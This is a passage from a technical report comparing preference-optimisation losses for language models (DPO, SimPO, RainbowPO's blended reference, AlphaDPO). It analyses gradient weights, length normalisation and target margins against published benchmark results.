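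The loss can fall this way because the value at which a ranking flips depends on the reference. Setting $\Delta_\theta = 0$ in the DPO loss shows that the policy ranks a pair correctly only once the pair's loss is at or below

$$-\log \sigma(-\beta \Delta_{\text{ref}}).$$

Every pair starts with a loss of 0.693. Before the policy can rank a pair correctly with β = 0.1, the loss must fall to 0.313 if the reference margin is −10, to 0.127 if it is −20 and to 0.007 if it is −50. These margins are summed over all the tokens, so long responses can easily produce large ones. The pairs that Chen and colleagues identified as hard to learn were much longer than the easy ones.

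Liu and colleagues found the same gap in the β sweep described in the previous section. The table shows, in percent, both accuracies for mistral-7b on held-out UltraFeedback pairs and the AlpacaEval 2 win rates from the same sweep.

| β | Reward accuracy | Ranking accuracy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| before DPO | 50.0 | 43.5 | 7.57 |
| 0.1 | 71.8 | 49.5 | 14.03 |
| 0.05 | 74.4 | 51.3 | 13.29 |
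| 0.02 | 74.6 | 54.4 | 16.06 |
| 0.01 | 75.1 | 60.5 | 16.25 |
| 0.005 | 76.6 | 70.4 | 12.36 |

At the usual β of 0.1, the implicit reward ranked 71.8% of pairs correctly, while the policy ranked only 49.5% correctly. A developer watching reward accuracy during training would think the model had learned most of the preferences. Meng and colleagues found a similar mismatch using per-token averages. In almost half of the training pairs that DPO's implicit reward ranked correctly, the policy gave the preferred response the lower average log-probability.

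Length explains only some of this. The SFT model starts at 43.5%, below chance, probably because preferred responses tend to be longer and so have lower total log-probabilities. But Zephyr and Tulu 2 were close to chance even with per-token averages.

### Premature satisfaction

The gradient weight may explain why DPO leaves so many pairs in the wrong order. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls the problem premature satisfaction. It affects pessimistic pairs, where the reference model gives the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one.

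In their example, β = 1, the reference margin is −3 and the policy margin is −1. The policy still makes the rejected response 2.7 times as probable as the preferred one, but its margin is 2 above the reference's, so the pair's gradient weight is only σ(−2) = 0.119. With an offset of zero, the weight would be 0.73, about six times as large. DPO's weight keeps shrinking as the policy improves, falling to 0.047 when the two responses are equally probable.

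A better reference reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. Yuan and colleagues scored the UltraFeedback training pairs with three versions of Llama-3-8B: the pretrained model, an SFT model, and the SFT model after further training with SimPO. The stronger references were pessimistic on fewer pairs, but even the SimPO-trained one was pessimistic on about 45% of them.

This 45% is based on differences in total log-probability, as in DPO, whereas SimPO trains on per-token averages. Suppose a preferred response has 200 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.5, and the rejected one has 150 tokens with an average of −0.6. The preferred response has the better average, but its total is −100 against −90 for the rejected one, so the pair counts as pessimistic. The 45% is the right figure for predicting how ordinary DPO would weight these pairs, but it doesn't show that the SimPO-trained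 model has the wrong preference on 45% of them.

The low weight helps when the label is wrong and the reference correctly ranks the rejected response higher, because it limits the effect of the error on training. Yuan and colleagues assume that labels are generally reliable and concede that their remedy, which ignores the reference on pessimistic pairs, may amplify label noise.

### Ranking accuracy and the quality of answers

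The mismatch argument assumes that a policy that ranks recorded responses correctly will also write better ones. The evidence for this is weak. In the table above, lowering β from 0.01 to 0.005 raised mistral-7b's ranking accuracy from 60.5% to 70.4%, but its win rate fell from 16.25 to 12.36. The other model in the sweep, tulu-2-7b, reached its highest ranking accuracy, 68.0%, at β = 0.005, where it stopped producing usable text.

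Chen and colleagues explicitly don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of model quality. They compared it with win rate in two experiments on Pythia 2.8B, using GPT-4 to judge answers to 500 training prompts. In the first, they followed one DPO run across checkpoints. In the second, they trained nine models, each with the reference margin in the loss multiplied by a different factor between 0 and 2. While the model's parameters stayed close to their starting values, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. Further away, ranking accuracy kept rising but win rate fell. In the first experiment, this happened while the loss on held-out pairs was still improving, so it wasn't ordinary overfitting.

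This is possible because a preference pair covers only two of the many responses a model could give. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of the preferred response from −100 to −150 and that of the rejected one from −95 to −160. The ranking is now correct, but the policy is far less likely to generate either response, and the lost probability has moved to responses that no judge compared.

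The mismatch is real, but removing it doesn't guarantee better answers. As the previous section showed, DPO did worse when Liu and colleagues simply deleted the reference model. The case for reference-free training therefore depends on what replaces the reference model, and SimPO is the best-known proposal.

### SimPO's reward and target margin

In SimPO's loss, $-\log \sigma(\beta m_\theta - \gamma)$, the reward for a response is β times its average log-probability per token. Meng and colleagues chose this average because they consider it close to the quantity that guides generation. It is commonly used to rank answers in multiple-choice tests and in beam search, which develops several partial answers at once and keeps the highest-ranked.

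Their claim is only approximately true. The chance that ordinary sampling produces a response is the response's total probability, whatever its average, and Chen and colleagues note that it is unclear how to sample from length-normalised probabilities. The SimPO evaluations do not rank whole answers by their averages either. On AlpacaEval 2, Meng and colleagues sampled tokens at random from the model's distribution, and on Arena-Hard they took the most probable token at each step. SimPO therefore removes the mismatch caused by the reference model but introduces a smaller mismatch between averages and totals.

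The target margin γ comes from an analogy with classifiers, which often generalise better when training forces a gap between the classes. Dividing γ by β puts it in the same units as the policy margin. The gradient weight is one half when $m_\theta = \gamma/\beta$, so this ratio is the target lead per token. The table shows the settings that Meng and colleagues chose and the resulting γ/β. The last column converts γ/β into a ratio of typical (geometric mean) token probabilities.

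| Setup | β | γ | γ/β | Probability ratio per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral base | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.80 | 2.23 |
| Mistral instruct | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 1.13 |
| Llama-3 base | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.65 |
| Llama-3 instruct | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.56 | 1.75 |
| Llama-3 instruct, stronger reward model | 10 | 3 | 0.30 | 1.35 |

The best ratio differs almost sevenfold between setups. For both Mistral models, γ is at the edge of the range Meng and colleagues searched (0.3 to 1.6), so the true optimum may lie outside it. They acknowledge having to tune γ by hand as a limitation. DPO with an SFT reference has no such setting, because the reference supplies a margin for each pair.

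### Which parts of SimPO matter

Meng and colleagues removed the two parts of SimPO one at a time, and in a later appendix they added each part to DPO. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and win rates on Arena-Hard.

| Loss | Base, AlpacaEval 2 | Base, Arena-Hard | Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 | Instruct, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 21.5 | 16.6 | 32.1 | 21.0 |
| SimPO with γ = 0 | 16.8 | 11.7 | 30.9 | 20.5 |
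| SimPO without length normalisation | 11.9 | 9.4 | 19.1 | 16.3 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 10.4 | 26.8 | 16.3 |
| DPO with length normalisation | 21.0 | 15.2 | 21.7 | 15.6 |
| DPO with an added γ | 15.2 | 10.3 | 23.0 | 14.7 |

SimPO depends most on length normalisation. Without it, the models wrote long, repetitive text and scored below DPO on AlpacaEval 2 in both setups. Meng and colleagues also measured the rank correlation between a response's length and its average log-probability, which was 0.82 for SimPO without normalisation, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for full SimPO. DPO's reference thus removes part of the length effect, but less than explicit normalisation does.

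The target margin has a less consistent effect. Setting it to zero lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score by 4.7 points in the base setup but by only 1.2 in the instruct setup, a drop within the benchmark's sampling error. The tuned margin γ in the instruct setup was only 0.3, so removing it barely changed the loss.

Two rows of the table come close to isolating the effect of the reference. SimPO with γ = 0 and DPO with length normalisation differ in form only in the offset, which is zero in SimPO and $\beta m_{\text{ref}}$ in DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, the version with the reference did better in the base setup (21.0 to 16.8) but much worse in the instruct setup (21.7 to 30.9), so the comparison does not show that either version is better in general. These are single runs, and the two versions may have used different values of β, but both gaps are well outside the sampling error.

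Most of SimPO's lead over DPO in the base setup seems to have little to do with dropping the reference model. Adding length normalisation to DPO raised its score from 15.1 to 21.0, close to SimPO's 21.5. Meng and colleagues attribute the improvement to a strong length bias in the base preference data. Normalisation didn't help DPO on the instruct data, where preferred and rejected responses have similar lengths.

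The SimPO experiments also varied γ in smaller steps. A larger γ steadily increased the share of held-out pairs in which the preferred response had the higher average log-probability per token, while the AlpacaEval 2 win rate first rose and then fell. Larger values also made the preferred responses less probable. Here too, ranking accuracy kept improving after the answers began to get worse.

### Memory and time

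Leaving out the reference also reduces training time and memory use. When Meng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on eight H100 processors, SimPO took about 20% less time than a standard DPO implementation and used about 10% less memory per processor. Earlier advocates of reference-free training had said DPO needed twice the memory and twice the processing time. The measured savings are smaller, presumably because the reference only scores responses, while the policy also needs memory and computation for its gradients and optimiser.

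Developers can avoid most of this overhead without changing the loss. Meng and colleagues note in a footnote that DPO can be as memory-efficient as SimPO if the reference model is run separately from preference training, but that this isn't standard practice. Developers who store the reference scores can also reuse them in later epochs or when trying other values of β. Efficiency is therefore a weak reason for choosing between the two losses, though it is a good reason to prefer SimPO to a DPO implementation that runs the reference model during training.

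### Supervised losses in place of the reference

Two earlier reference-free methods add a supervised loss instead of a target margin. Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, developed CPO for machine translation. They replaced the reference with a uniform distribution, which gives every response the same probability, so CPO's offset is zero. They prove that their preference loss is an upper bound, up to a constant, on a DPO loss. But the reference in that DPO loss is an ideal policy that already matches the preferred data, so the theorem doesn't show that CPO approximates DPO with an SFT reference. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, dropped the separate SFT stage as well as the reference. They noticed that supervised training on preferred responses also raises the probability of rejected ones, so they added a small penalty to the supervised loss. The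 penalty compares the odds $P/(1-P)$ of the two responses, where $P$ is the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities. Zhao and colleagues note in *RainbowPO* that using the geometric mean gives ORPO a form of length normalisation too.

Meng and colleagues tried adding a supervised term to SimPO. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the stronger reward model, this lowered the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 53.7 to 41.4 but raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 55.7% to 64.1%. The model had originally scored 68.7% on GSM8K, so the term recovered much of the loss. This suggests that adding the supervised term preserves existing abilities but gives up much of the improvement in chat.

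Ordinary SimPO has neither a supervised term nor a KL penalty. Meng and colleagues say that a small learning rate, varied training data and the robustness of language models are enough to prevent forgetting in practice. They tested the learning rate after users complained that the released Llama-3 models had become worse at other tasks. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, the win rate rose from 26.0% to 44.6% and accuracy on GSM8K without worked examples fell slightly, from 78.5% to 77.0%. Doubling the learning rate raised the win rate to 53.7% but cut accuracy to 57.4%. Gemma-2-9B showed no comparable loss of accuracy at any of the three learning rates they tried, so the risk of forgetting depends on the model as well as the training loss.

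### The target margin when judges disagree

The analogy with classifiers treats every label as correct, but preference labels are often close calls. A short calculation, original to this report, shows what γ does in such cases.

Suppose many judges compare the same two responses and a share $p$ prefer the first. Let $z = \beta m_\theta$ be the scaled margin of the first response over the second. When a judge prefers the first, the SimPO loss is $-\log\sigma(z-\gamma)$. When a judge prefers the second, the margin changes sign and the loss is $-\log\sigma(-z-\gamma)$. The average loss is

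$$L(z) = -p\log\sigma(z-\gamma) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-z-\gamma),$$

and its slope is zero where

$$p\,\sigma(\gamma - z) = (1-p)\,\sigma(\gamma + z).$$

With γ = 0, the solution is $z = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, the usual Bradley-Terry value. For other values of γ, write $k = p/(1-p)$. The condition becomes a quadratic equation in $e^z$, with the solution

$$e^{z} = \frac{k - 1 + \sqrt{(k-1)^2 + 4k\,e^{-2\gamma}}}{2e^{-\gamma}}.$$

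| Share of judges who prefer the first response | Best $z$, γ = 0 | Best $z$, γ = 1 | Best $z$, γ = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.73 | 1.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 1.43 | 1.94 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 3.10 | 3.69 |

SimPO's target margin γ increases the scaled margin more for stronger preferences, rather than adding the same amount to each. With γ = 1, an even split stays at zero, a 70% preference moves from 0.85 to 1.43, and a 90% preference moves from 2.20 to 3.10. Without γ, a scaled margin of 1.43 would correspond to 81% agreement, so SimPO with γ = 1 trains the policy to treat a 70% preference like an 81% one.

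The fixed margin γ always applies in favour of whichever response the judge chose, so its effects in the two directions cancel if the judges split evenly. A reference margin instead changes sign when the two responses swap places. In DPO the best scaled margin is $\beta\Delta_{\text{ref}} + \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, so the reference shifts it by the same amount however the judges split. This difference matters for methods that treat γ as the margin of another reference policy, as the blends in the next section do.

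When preferences are almost evenly split, γ has nearly the same effect as a smaller β. Setting γ = 1 multiplies the best margin by about 1.86, and dividing β by 1.86 would multiply $m_\theta$ by the same factor. The two differ for strong preferences, where γ adds at most its own value to $z$. For the main experiments, Meng and colleagues list only 2.0 and 2.5 as the values of β they searched for SimPO, so their ablation doesn't show whether a smaller β could have replaced the target margin.

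Most datasets record only one judgement per pair, so the calculation applies to the extent that the policy treats similar pairs alike. A policy that memorises individual pairs can keep lowering its loss by widening every margin, including those of mislabelled pairs. If the model already ranks the two responses in a mislabelled pair correctly, SimPO gives that pair a large weight from the start. DPO gives it an initial weight of one half, which falls as the policy moves toward the wrong label.

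## Blending the reference model and the margin in fixed proportion

A reference model and a fixed margin each give the loss one number to subtract per pair, so a developer can also subtract a weighted average of the two. The main study of such a blend is *RainbowPO* (ICLR 2025). Zhao and colleagues wanted to know which of the many published changes to DPO improve it, and whether the useful ones work together. They followed the example of Rainbow, a 2018 project that combined improvements to the deep Q-network, a reinforcement-learning algorithm. They sorted the changes to DPO into seven kinds, tested them separately and in combination, and built a new loss from three that helped. One of the three is a blended reference, which grew out of a puzzle about SimPO's margin.

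### A margin that helps SimPO but not DPO

If forcing a gap between responses helps a model generalise, as the analogy behind SimPO's γ suggests, it should help DPO as well. Zhao and colleagues tested this by adding γ to DPO's offset:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta \Delta_\theta - \beta \Delta_{\text{ref}} - \gamma\big).$$

They kept β at its best value for DPO and tried margins from 0.01 to 0.5. Scores fell steadily as the margin grew, and length-normalised DPO didn't benefit from a margin either. Meng and colleagues' scores in the previous section also showed no real gain from adding γ to DPO.

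The trend is more informative than the individual scores. In the main comparison of components, DPO with a margin had a raw win rate of 39.85%, against 42.29% without one. But the margin Zhao and colleagues list for that run is only 0.001, which raises a pair's initial gradient weight from 0.5 to 0.50025. Such a small change is very unlikely to have lowered the win rate by 2.4 points. The run also used a β of 0.005 instead of 0.01, so the drop probably comes from β or from chance.

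One possible explanation for the trend is that the effects of γ and β overlap. The calculation at the end of the previous section also applies to DPO, with the gained margin $\beta D$ in place of SimPO's scaled margin. Zhao and colleagues had already found the best β, and for close calls adding γ acts like lowering β below that value, so one would expect the score to drop. Meng and colleagues had tuned SimPO's β less thoroughly, which left more room for γ to improve the score. The overlap can explain a mild decline but probably not a steep one, because even γ = 0.5 is equivalent to dividing β by only about 1.3.

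### The margin as a hypothetical policy

Zhao and colleagues argue instead that γ works in SimPO because it takes the place of a reference policy. If there is a "good policy" $\pi_\gamma$ that favours the preferred response in every pair by the same amount per token, then SimPO is length-normalised DPO with $\pi_\gamma$ as its reference. In the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), the same seven researchers assume that $\pi_\gamma$ exists.

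The offset in length-normalised DPO is β times the reference's per-token margin. For that product to equal γ, the margin of $\pi_\gamma$ must be γ/β, or equivalently

$$\frac{\pi_\gamma(y_w \mid x)^{1/|y_w|}}{\pi_\gamma(y_l \mid x)^{1/|y_l|}} = e^{\gamma/\beta}.$$

Zhao and colleagues write the right-hand side as $e^{\gamma}$, which would make the offset βγ. This may be only a slip in notation, but their experiments use β = 10, so the two versions of the offset differ by a factor of ten.

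Their argument for blending is that the SFT model may be too conservative a reference, while $\pi_\gamma$ alone discards the information in the SFT model. So they take a geometric average of the two policies, with weight α on the SFT model:

$$\pi_{\alpha,\gamma}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\alpha}\, \pi_\gamma(y \mid x)^{1-\alpha}}{C(x)}, \qquad C(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\alpha}\, \pi_\gamma(y \mid x)^{1-\alpha}.$$

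A geometric average is convenient because it becomes an ordinary weighted average once we take logarithms. Divide each log-probability by the response's length, subtract within the pair and multiply by β. The offset for the blended reference is

$$\alpha \beta m_{\text{ref}} + (1-\alpha)\gamma - \beta \log C(x)\left(\frac{1}{|y_w|} - \frac{1}{|y_l|}\right).$$

Zhao and colleagues keep the first two terms, which gives the loss

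$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta m_\theta - \alpha \beta m_{\text{ref}} - (1-\alpha)\gamma\big).$$

With α = 0 this is SimPO, and with α = 1 it is length-normalised DPO.

The third term vanishes if the two responses have equal lengths, or at either end of the range of α, where $C(x) = 1$. Between those ends, $C(x)$ is at most 1, so an exact blend would require a larger margin when the preferred response is the shorter one. If β = 10, $\log C(x) = -20$, and the preferred and rejected responses have 200 and 400 tokens, the missing term is 0.5. This value of $C(x)$ is only illustrative, because $C(x)$ can't be computed without specifying the policy. Length-normalised DPO already omits a term of the same form containing $Z(x)$, so the blend changes the size of an existing error but doesn't add a new kind.

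### Whether the hypothetical policy exists

The blend inherits a justification from DPO only if $\pi_\gamma$ is a policy. Whether it can be one depends on the dataset.

Suppose a judge ranks three responses to a prompt, A above B above C, and the dataset contains all three pairs. Write $\ell$ for a response's average log-probability per token under $\pi_\gamma$. A constant margin requires

$$\ell_A - \ell_B = \frac{\gamma}{\beta}, \qquad \ell_B - \ell_C = \frac{\gamma}{\beta}, \qquad \ell_A - \ell_C = \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

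Adding the first two equations gives $\ell_A - \ell_C = 2\gamma/\beta$, which contradicts the third unless $\gamma = 0$. Therefore, no policy can give every pair in such a dataset the same positive margin.

Zhao and colleagues avoid the contradiction because they keep only the best and worst of five sampled responses for each prompt, which gives one pair per prompt. A suitable policy then exists and is easy to construct. Suppose γ/β = 0.3 and both responses have 200 tokens. Let the rejected response have an average log-probability of −1.0 per token and the preferred one −0.7. Their total probabilities are then $e^{-200}$ and $e^{-140}$, which leaves almost all of the probability for other responses. The definition of $\pi_\gamma$ doesn't restrict where that probability goes, so a policy that puts it on strings of repeated commas satisfies the definition as well as one that puts it on fluent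 text.

This undermines the analogy with the SFT model. The main argument for an SFT reference was that it gives low probability to bad text that no judge has seen, and $\pi_\gamma$ is undefined on that text. $\pi_\gamma$ also depends on the labels. If a judge reverses her preference on a pair, the SFT model stays the same and its margin changes sign, but $\pi_\gamma$ becomes a different policy. Zhao and colleagues describe their blend as consistent with the finding by Liu, Liu and Cohan that a stronger reference can help DPO. But those stronger references were trained language models that could score any response, whereas $\pi_\gamma$ is strong only in the sense that it agrees with the training labels.

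Disagreement between judges causes another difficulty. If the same pair appears twice with opposite labels, $\pi_\gamma$ would have to favour each response over the other, so again no such policy exists. The calculation from the previous section shows what the blended loss does in this case. Let $z$ be the scaled margin of the first response over the second, let $m_{\text{ref}}$ be the reference's margin in the same direction, and let $p$ be the share of judges who prefer the first. The best value is

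$$z = \alpha\beta m_{\text{ref}} + u,$$

where $u$ is the best scaled margin for SimPO with a target margin of $(1-\alpha)\gamma$.

When $\beta m_{\text{ref}} = -1.5$, γ = 3, α = 0.5 and the labels are split evenly between the two responses, $u = 0$ and the best scaled margin is −0.75, half the reference's own. If $\pi_\gamma$ were a real reference with a fixed preference for the first response, it would add 1.5, making the best scaled margin +0.75. So the blended loss behaves like DPO with a mixed reference only when the labels for each pair always agree.

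### SimPO's reference as a uniform distribution

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaDPO*, offer a rival reading of SimPO. They also treat it as DPO with a hidden reference, but their candidate is a uniform distribution over the vocabulary, $U$. Their theorem puts $U$ into the DPO loss and identifies SimPO's margin as

$$\gamma = \beta\big(\log U(y_w \mid x) - \log U(y_l \mid x)\big),$$

which they call a constant.

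A uniform distribution over a vocabulary of $V$ tokens gives every token the probability $1/V$, so a response of $|y|$ tokens has the log-probability $-|y| \log V$. Dividing by length leaves $-\log V$ for every response. The per-token margin is therefore zero, so a uniform reference model matches SimPO only when γ = 0. Without length normalisation, the margin is $(|y_l| - |y_w|)\log V$, which varies with the difference in length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it is about +576 if the preferred response is 50 tokens shorter and −576 if it is 50 tokens longer.

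Wu and colleagues argue that two responses can have different probabilities under a uniform policy because a reward model chooses which one counts as preferred, so the chance of being selected depends on the scores. Selection does depend on the scores, but the DPO loss contains the probability that the reference generates a response, and the reward model's later choice doesn't change that. If the reference is redefined to include the selection, it depends on the labels, just as $\pi_\gamma$ does. Wu and colleagues themselves say that the uniform assumption lacks a solid theoretical foundation, and their loss replaces the fixed margin with one that varies from pair to pair.

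A positive γ does not correspond to an ordinary reference policy under either reading, so the blend has to be justified by how it treats pairs during training and by the scores it produces.

### How blending reweights the pairs

A worked example shows what α does. With β = 10 and γ = 3, SimPO's target is 0.30 per token. The reference ranks one pair wrongly, with $m_{\text{ref}} = -0.15$, and another correctly, with $m_{\text{ref}} = 0.25$. The policy starts as a copy of the reference and later reaches $m_\theta = 0.10$ on both pairs. The table gives each pair's gradient weight.

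| Pair and stage | α = 0 (SimPO) | α = 0.5 | α = 1 (length-normalised DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $m_{\text{ref}} = -0.15$, at the start | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| $m_{\text{ref}} = -0.15$, at $m_\theta = 0.10$ | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| $m_{\text{ref}} = 0.25$, at the start | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| $m_{\text{ref}} = 0.25$, at $m_\theta = 0.10$ | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.82 |

At the later stage, α hardly affects the weight on the second pair. The policy's margin there is below both the reference's 0.25 and SimPO's 0.30, so every version of the loss still gives the pair a large weight. α matters much more for the first pair, whose margin has risen by 0.25 per token and whose responses the policy now ranks correctly. Length-normalised DPO has almost stopped training on this pair, SimPO is still raising its margin toward 0.30, and the blend gives it a moderate weight.

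That is an improvement if the label is right, because the blend reduces premature satisfaction, but if the label is wrong, the blend keeps pushing the policy toward the worse response, though with half of SimPO's weight.

The weight reaches one half at

$$m_\theta = \alpha m_{\text{ref}} + (1-\alpha)\frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

For the first pair, the halfway point is 0.075 at α = 0.5, so the loss keeps a weight above one half until the preferred response is ahead by that much. The halfway point still falls below zero if the reference is pessimistic enough, which at α = 0.5 and γ/β = 0.30 means $m_{\text{ref}}$ below −0.30. A fixed blend therefore reduces premature satisfaction but doesn't rule it out.

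Blending also makes the first steps of training more uniform. At the start $m_\theta = m_{\text{ref}}$, and the quantity inside σ in the loss becomes

$$\beta m_{\text{ref}} - \alpha\beta m_{\text{ref}} - (1-\alpha)\gamma = (1-\alpha)\big(\beta m_{\text{ref}} - \gamma\big).$$

As α rises, this value shrinks toward zero for every pair and the gradient weights move toward one half. This lowers the weight of pairs that SimPO would emphasise and raises the weight of pairs that it would nearly ignore. For example, a pair with $m_{\text{ref}} = 0.5$ has an initial weight of 0.12 in SimPO and 0.27 at α = 0.5.

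### Two settings instead of one

The idea of mixing two policies suggests that more of one must mean less of the other. The loss itself has no such restriction. Write the offset as

$$a\,\beta m_{\text{ref}} + b.$$

The blend sets $a = \alpha$ and $b = (1-\alpha)\gamma$. Because γ is free, $b$ can take any positive value when α is below 1, so the blend subtracts a chosen fraction of the reference margin and a separately chosen constant. Adding a margin to length-normalised DPO, which did not help, corresponds to $a = 1$ with a positive $b$.

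Zhao and colleagues tried only a small part of the possible combinations of α and γ. They first set α = 0 and tuned γ, as for SimPO. Then they kept that γ and tried α at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. This saves many training runs, but the best γ may change once the reference model is included.

Zhao and colleagues list α = 0.25, β = 10 and γ = 0.1 for the length-normalised blend. At these values, the discrepancy between $e^{\gamma}$ and $e^{\gamma/\beta}$ matters. If the code follows the loss as printed, the constant part of the offset is 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.075, which can change a pair's gradient weight by at most 0.02. The blend is then almost the same as length-normalised DPO with three quarters of the reference margin removed. If the code follows the printed definition of $\pi_\gamma$, the constant is 0.75 and can change a weight by up to 0.19.

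Both values of γ/β, 0.01 and 0.1, are far below the 0.30 that Meng and colleagues chose when they trained the same starting model with a stronger reward model. So the improvement may come mainly from weakening the SFT reference rather than from the margin. A run with α = 0.25 and γ = 0 would separate the two effects. Chen and colleagues varied the reference margin in this way in nine Pythia models, but without length normalisation.

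### Scores with and without the blend

Zhao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three epochs unless otherwise stated. They built the pairs from UltraFeedback prompts, as in Meng and colleagues' instruct setup, and scored the responses with the reward model ArmoRM. They evaluated on AlpacaEval 2 with two judges, the usual GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Llama-3-70B-Instruct agrees with people 67.5% of the time, about as often as GPT-4 Turbo does. In the table, "LC" is the length-controlled win rate and "raw" is the uncorrected one, both in percent.

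| Loss | GPT-4 Turbo, LC | GPT-4 Turbo, raw | Llama-3-70B, LC | Llama-3-70B, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.88 | 42.29 | 57.78 | 57.96 |
| DPO with the blend | 40.18 | 41.25 | 60.67 | 57.95 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 44.27 | 42.37 | 61.37 | 58.94 |
| Length-normalised DPO with the blend | 47.45 | 45.89 | 61.91 | 58.07 |

With length normalisation, the blend gained 3.2 points on the main measure. Zhao and colleagues give standard errors of 0.75 and 0.70 for the two scores, so the gap is about three times what the choice of questions would typically produce. The Llama judge's scores are much weaker evidence for the blend, which gained 0.5 points after length correction but lost 0.9 before it.

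Zhao and colleagues chose α by its AlpacaEval 2 score, which may have inflated the main result too. The range they searched includes both unblended losses. If all five values of α were equally good and their scores varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.75 points, the highest score would still be about 0.9 points above the average. That gap is well short of 3.2 points, but variation between training runs would increase it.

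Without length normalisation, the blend lowered the main score by 1.7 points. Zhao and colleagues note that components that look independent in the mathematics depend on each other in practice. Length may explain this case, because a blend with α = 0.25 removes three quarters of the reference margin that corrects for length in DPO.

Suppose the preferred response is 100 tokens longer and every token in both responses has a log-probability of −0.5, so that the policy's margin and the reference model's margin both start at −50. In DPO the two margins cancel and the weight is 0.50. With the blend, at the β = 0.01 and γ = 0.1 that Zhao and colleagues used, the weight is 0.61. If the preferred response is instead 100 tokens shorter, the weight is 0.43. The blended loss gives more weight to pairs whose preferred response is longer, which could teach the model to write longer responses. Reducing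 the reference margin is safer when log-probabilities are averaged per token.

### The blend inside RainbowPO

The complete RainbowPO loss adds what Zhao and colleagues call contextual scaling to length normalisation and blending. It multiplies everything inside σ by a factor φ, taken from an earlier method called MallowsPO. To compute φ, the reference model's uncertainty about each next token, measured from 0 to 1, is averaged over the two responses, and φ is the negative logarithm of that average. A pair with uncertainty 0.1 gets φ = 2.3, and one with uncertainty 0.5 gets φ = 0.69. Pairs on which the reference model is more certain therefore have a larger effective β. Zhao and colleagues also changed the warm-up, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises to its full value.

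| Loss | GPT-4 Turbo, LC | GPT-4 Turbo, raw | Llama-3-70B, LC | Llama-3-70B, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO, adjusted warm-up | 48.40 | 44.57 | 60.90 | 56.46 |
| Blend, adjusted warm-up | 48.52 | 45.88 | 63.37 | 59.95 |
| RainbowPO (blend and contextual scaling) | 51.66 | 47.92 | 63.94 | 59.69 |
| RainbowPO without the blend | 50.52 | 47.49 | 64.64 | 60.43 |

The first two rows give the cleanest comparison between SimPO and the blend. In the settings Zhao and colleagues list, the two runs have the same β, γ, learning rate and warm-up and differ only in α, which is 0 for SimPO and 0.25 for the blend. They are practically tied on the main measure, at 48.40 for SimPO and 48.52 for the blend. With the Llama judge, the blend scores 2.5 points higher after length correction.

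The evidence for the blend is hard to interpret because its ranking against the two methods it combines depends on the judge. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, it is clearly ahead of length-normalised DPO but level with SimPO, while with Llama-3-70B it is ahead of SimPO but roughly level with length-normalised DPO. When Zhao and colleagues swept α to choose its value, an intermediate blend did beat both ends of the range with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The adjusted warm-up seems to have removed most of the lead over SimPO.

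RainbowPO's full score of 51.66 is 3.3 points above SimPO's, and nearly all of that difference appears when contextual scaling is added. Removing the blend from the complete method lowers the main score by 1.1 points, to 50.52. Each score has a standard error of 0.78, so the choice of questions alone could easily produce a gap of that size. With the Llama judge, the version without the blend scores 0.7 points higher on both measures. Removing length normalisation instead lowers the main score much further, to 45.68.

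The blend may contribute less here because its effect overlaps with that of contextual scaling. Both make pairs count unequally from the first step, since φ also multiplies each pair's gradient. If the benefit comes from treating pairs differently early on, adding the second method should help less. Zhao and colleagues did not set out to test this, and the change from 3.2 points to 1.1 could also be chance.

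Longer training helped RainbowPO more than SimPO. After one epoch, they scored 48.08 and 47.96 on the main measure. After three epochs, with further tuning, they scored 51.66 and 48.40, while DPO rose from 37.95 to 43.65. Zhao and colleagues say they have no explanation. The blended offset alone doesn't account for the difference, since the blend without contextual scaling scored 48.52 after three epochs, about the same as SimPO. If the reference margin were enough to make repeated passes safer by restraining the policy, that blend should also have clearly outscored SimPO, which has no such margin.

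All these results come from one starting model and one benchmark, which Zhao and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. The best α could well differ for another model, because it depends on how often and how strongly the reference model ranks pairs wrongly.

Trying several values of α requires little beyond the training runs, because the blend can reuse stored reference scores. The DPO training code from Ai2, the research institute behind the Tulu models, already stores these scores. Its default loss is length-normalised DPO, which corresponds to α = 1.

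## Setting the offset separately for each pair

A fixed blend subtracts the same fraction of the reference margin and the same constant for every pair. But an SFT model can rank one pair well and another badly, so a fraction that suits one may not suit the other. AlphaDPO and Hybrid-DPO therefore set the offset by a rule that depends on the pair. AlphaDPO raises a pair's target as the policy improves on that pair. Hybrid-DPO uses the reference margin only where the reference model ranks the pair the same way as the label.

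### AlphaDPO's moving target

Wu and colleagues want a reference that separates preferred from rejected responses, which they say the SFT model often fails to do, and that also adapts to each pair, which SimPO's constant can't do. They replace the SFT model in the DPO loss with an implicit reference,

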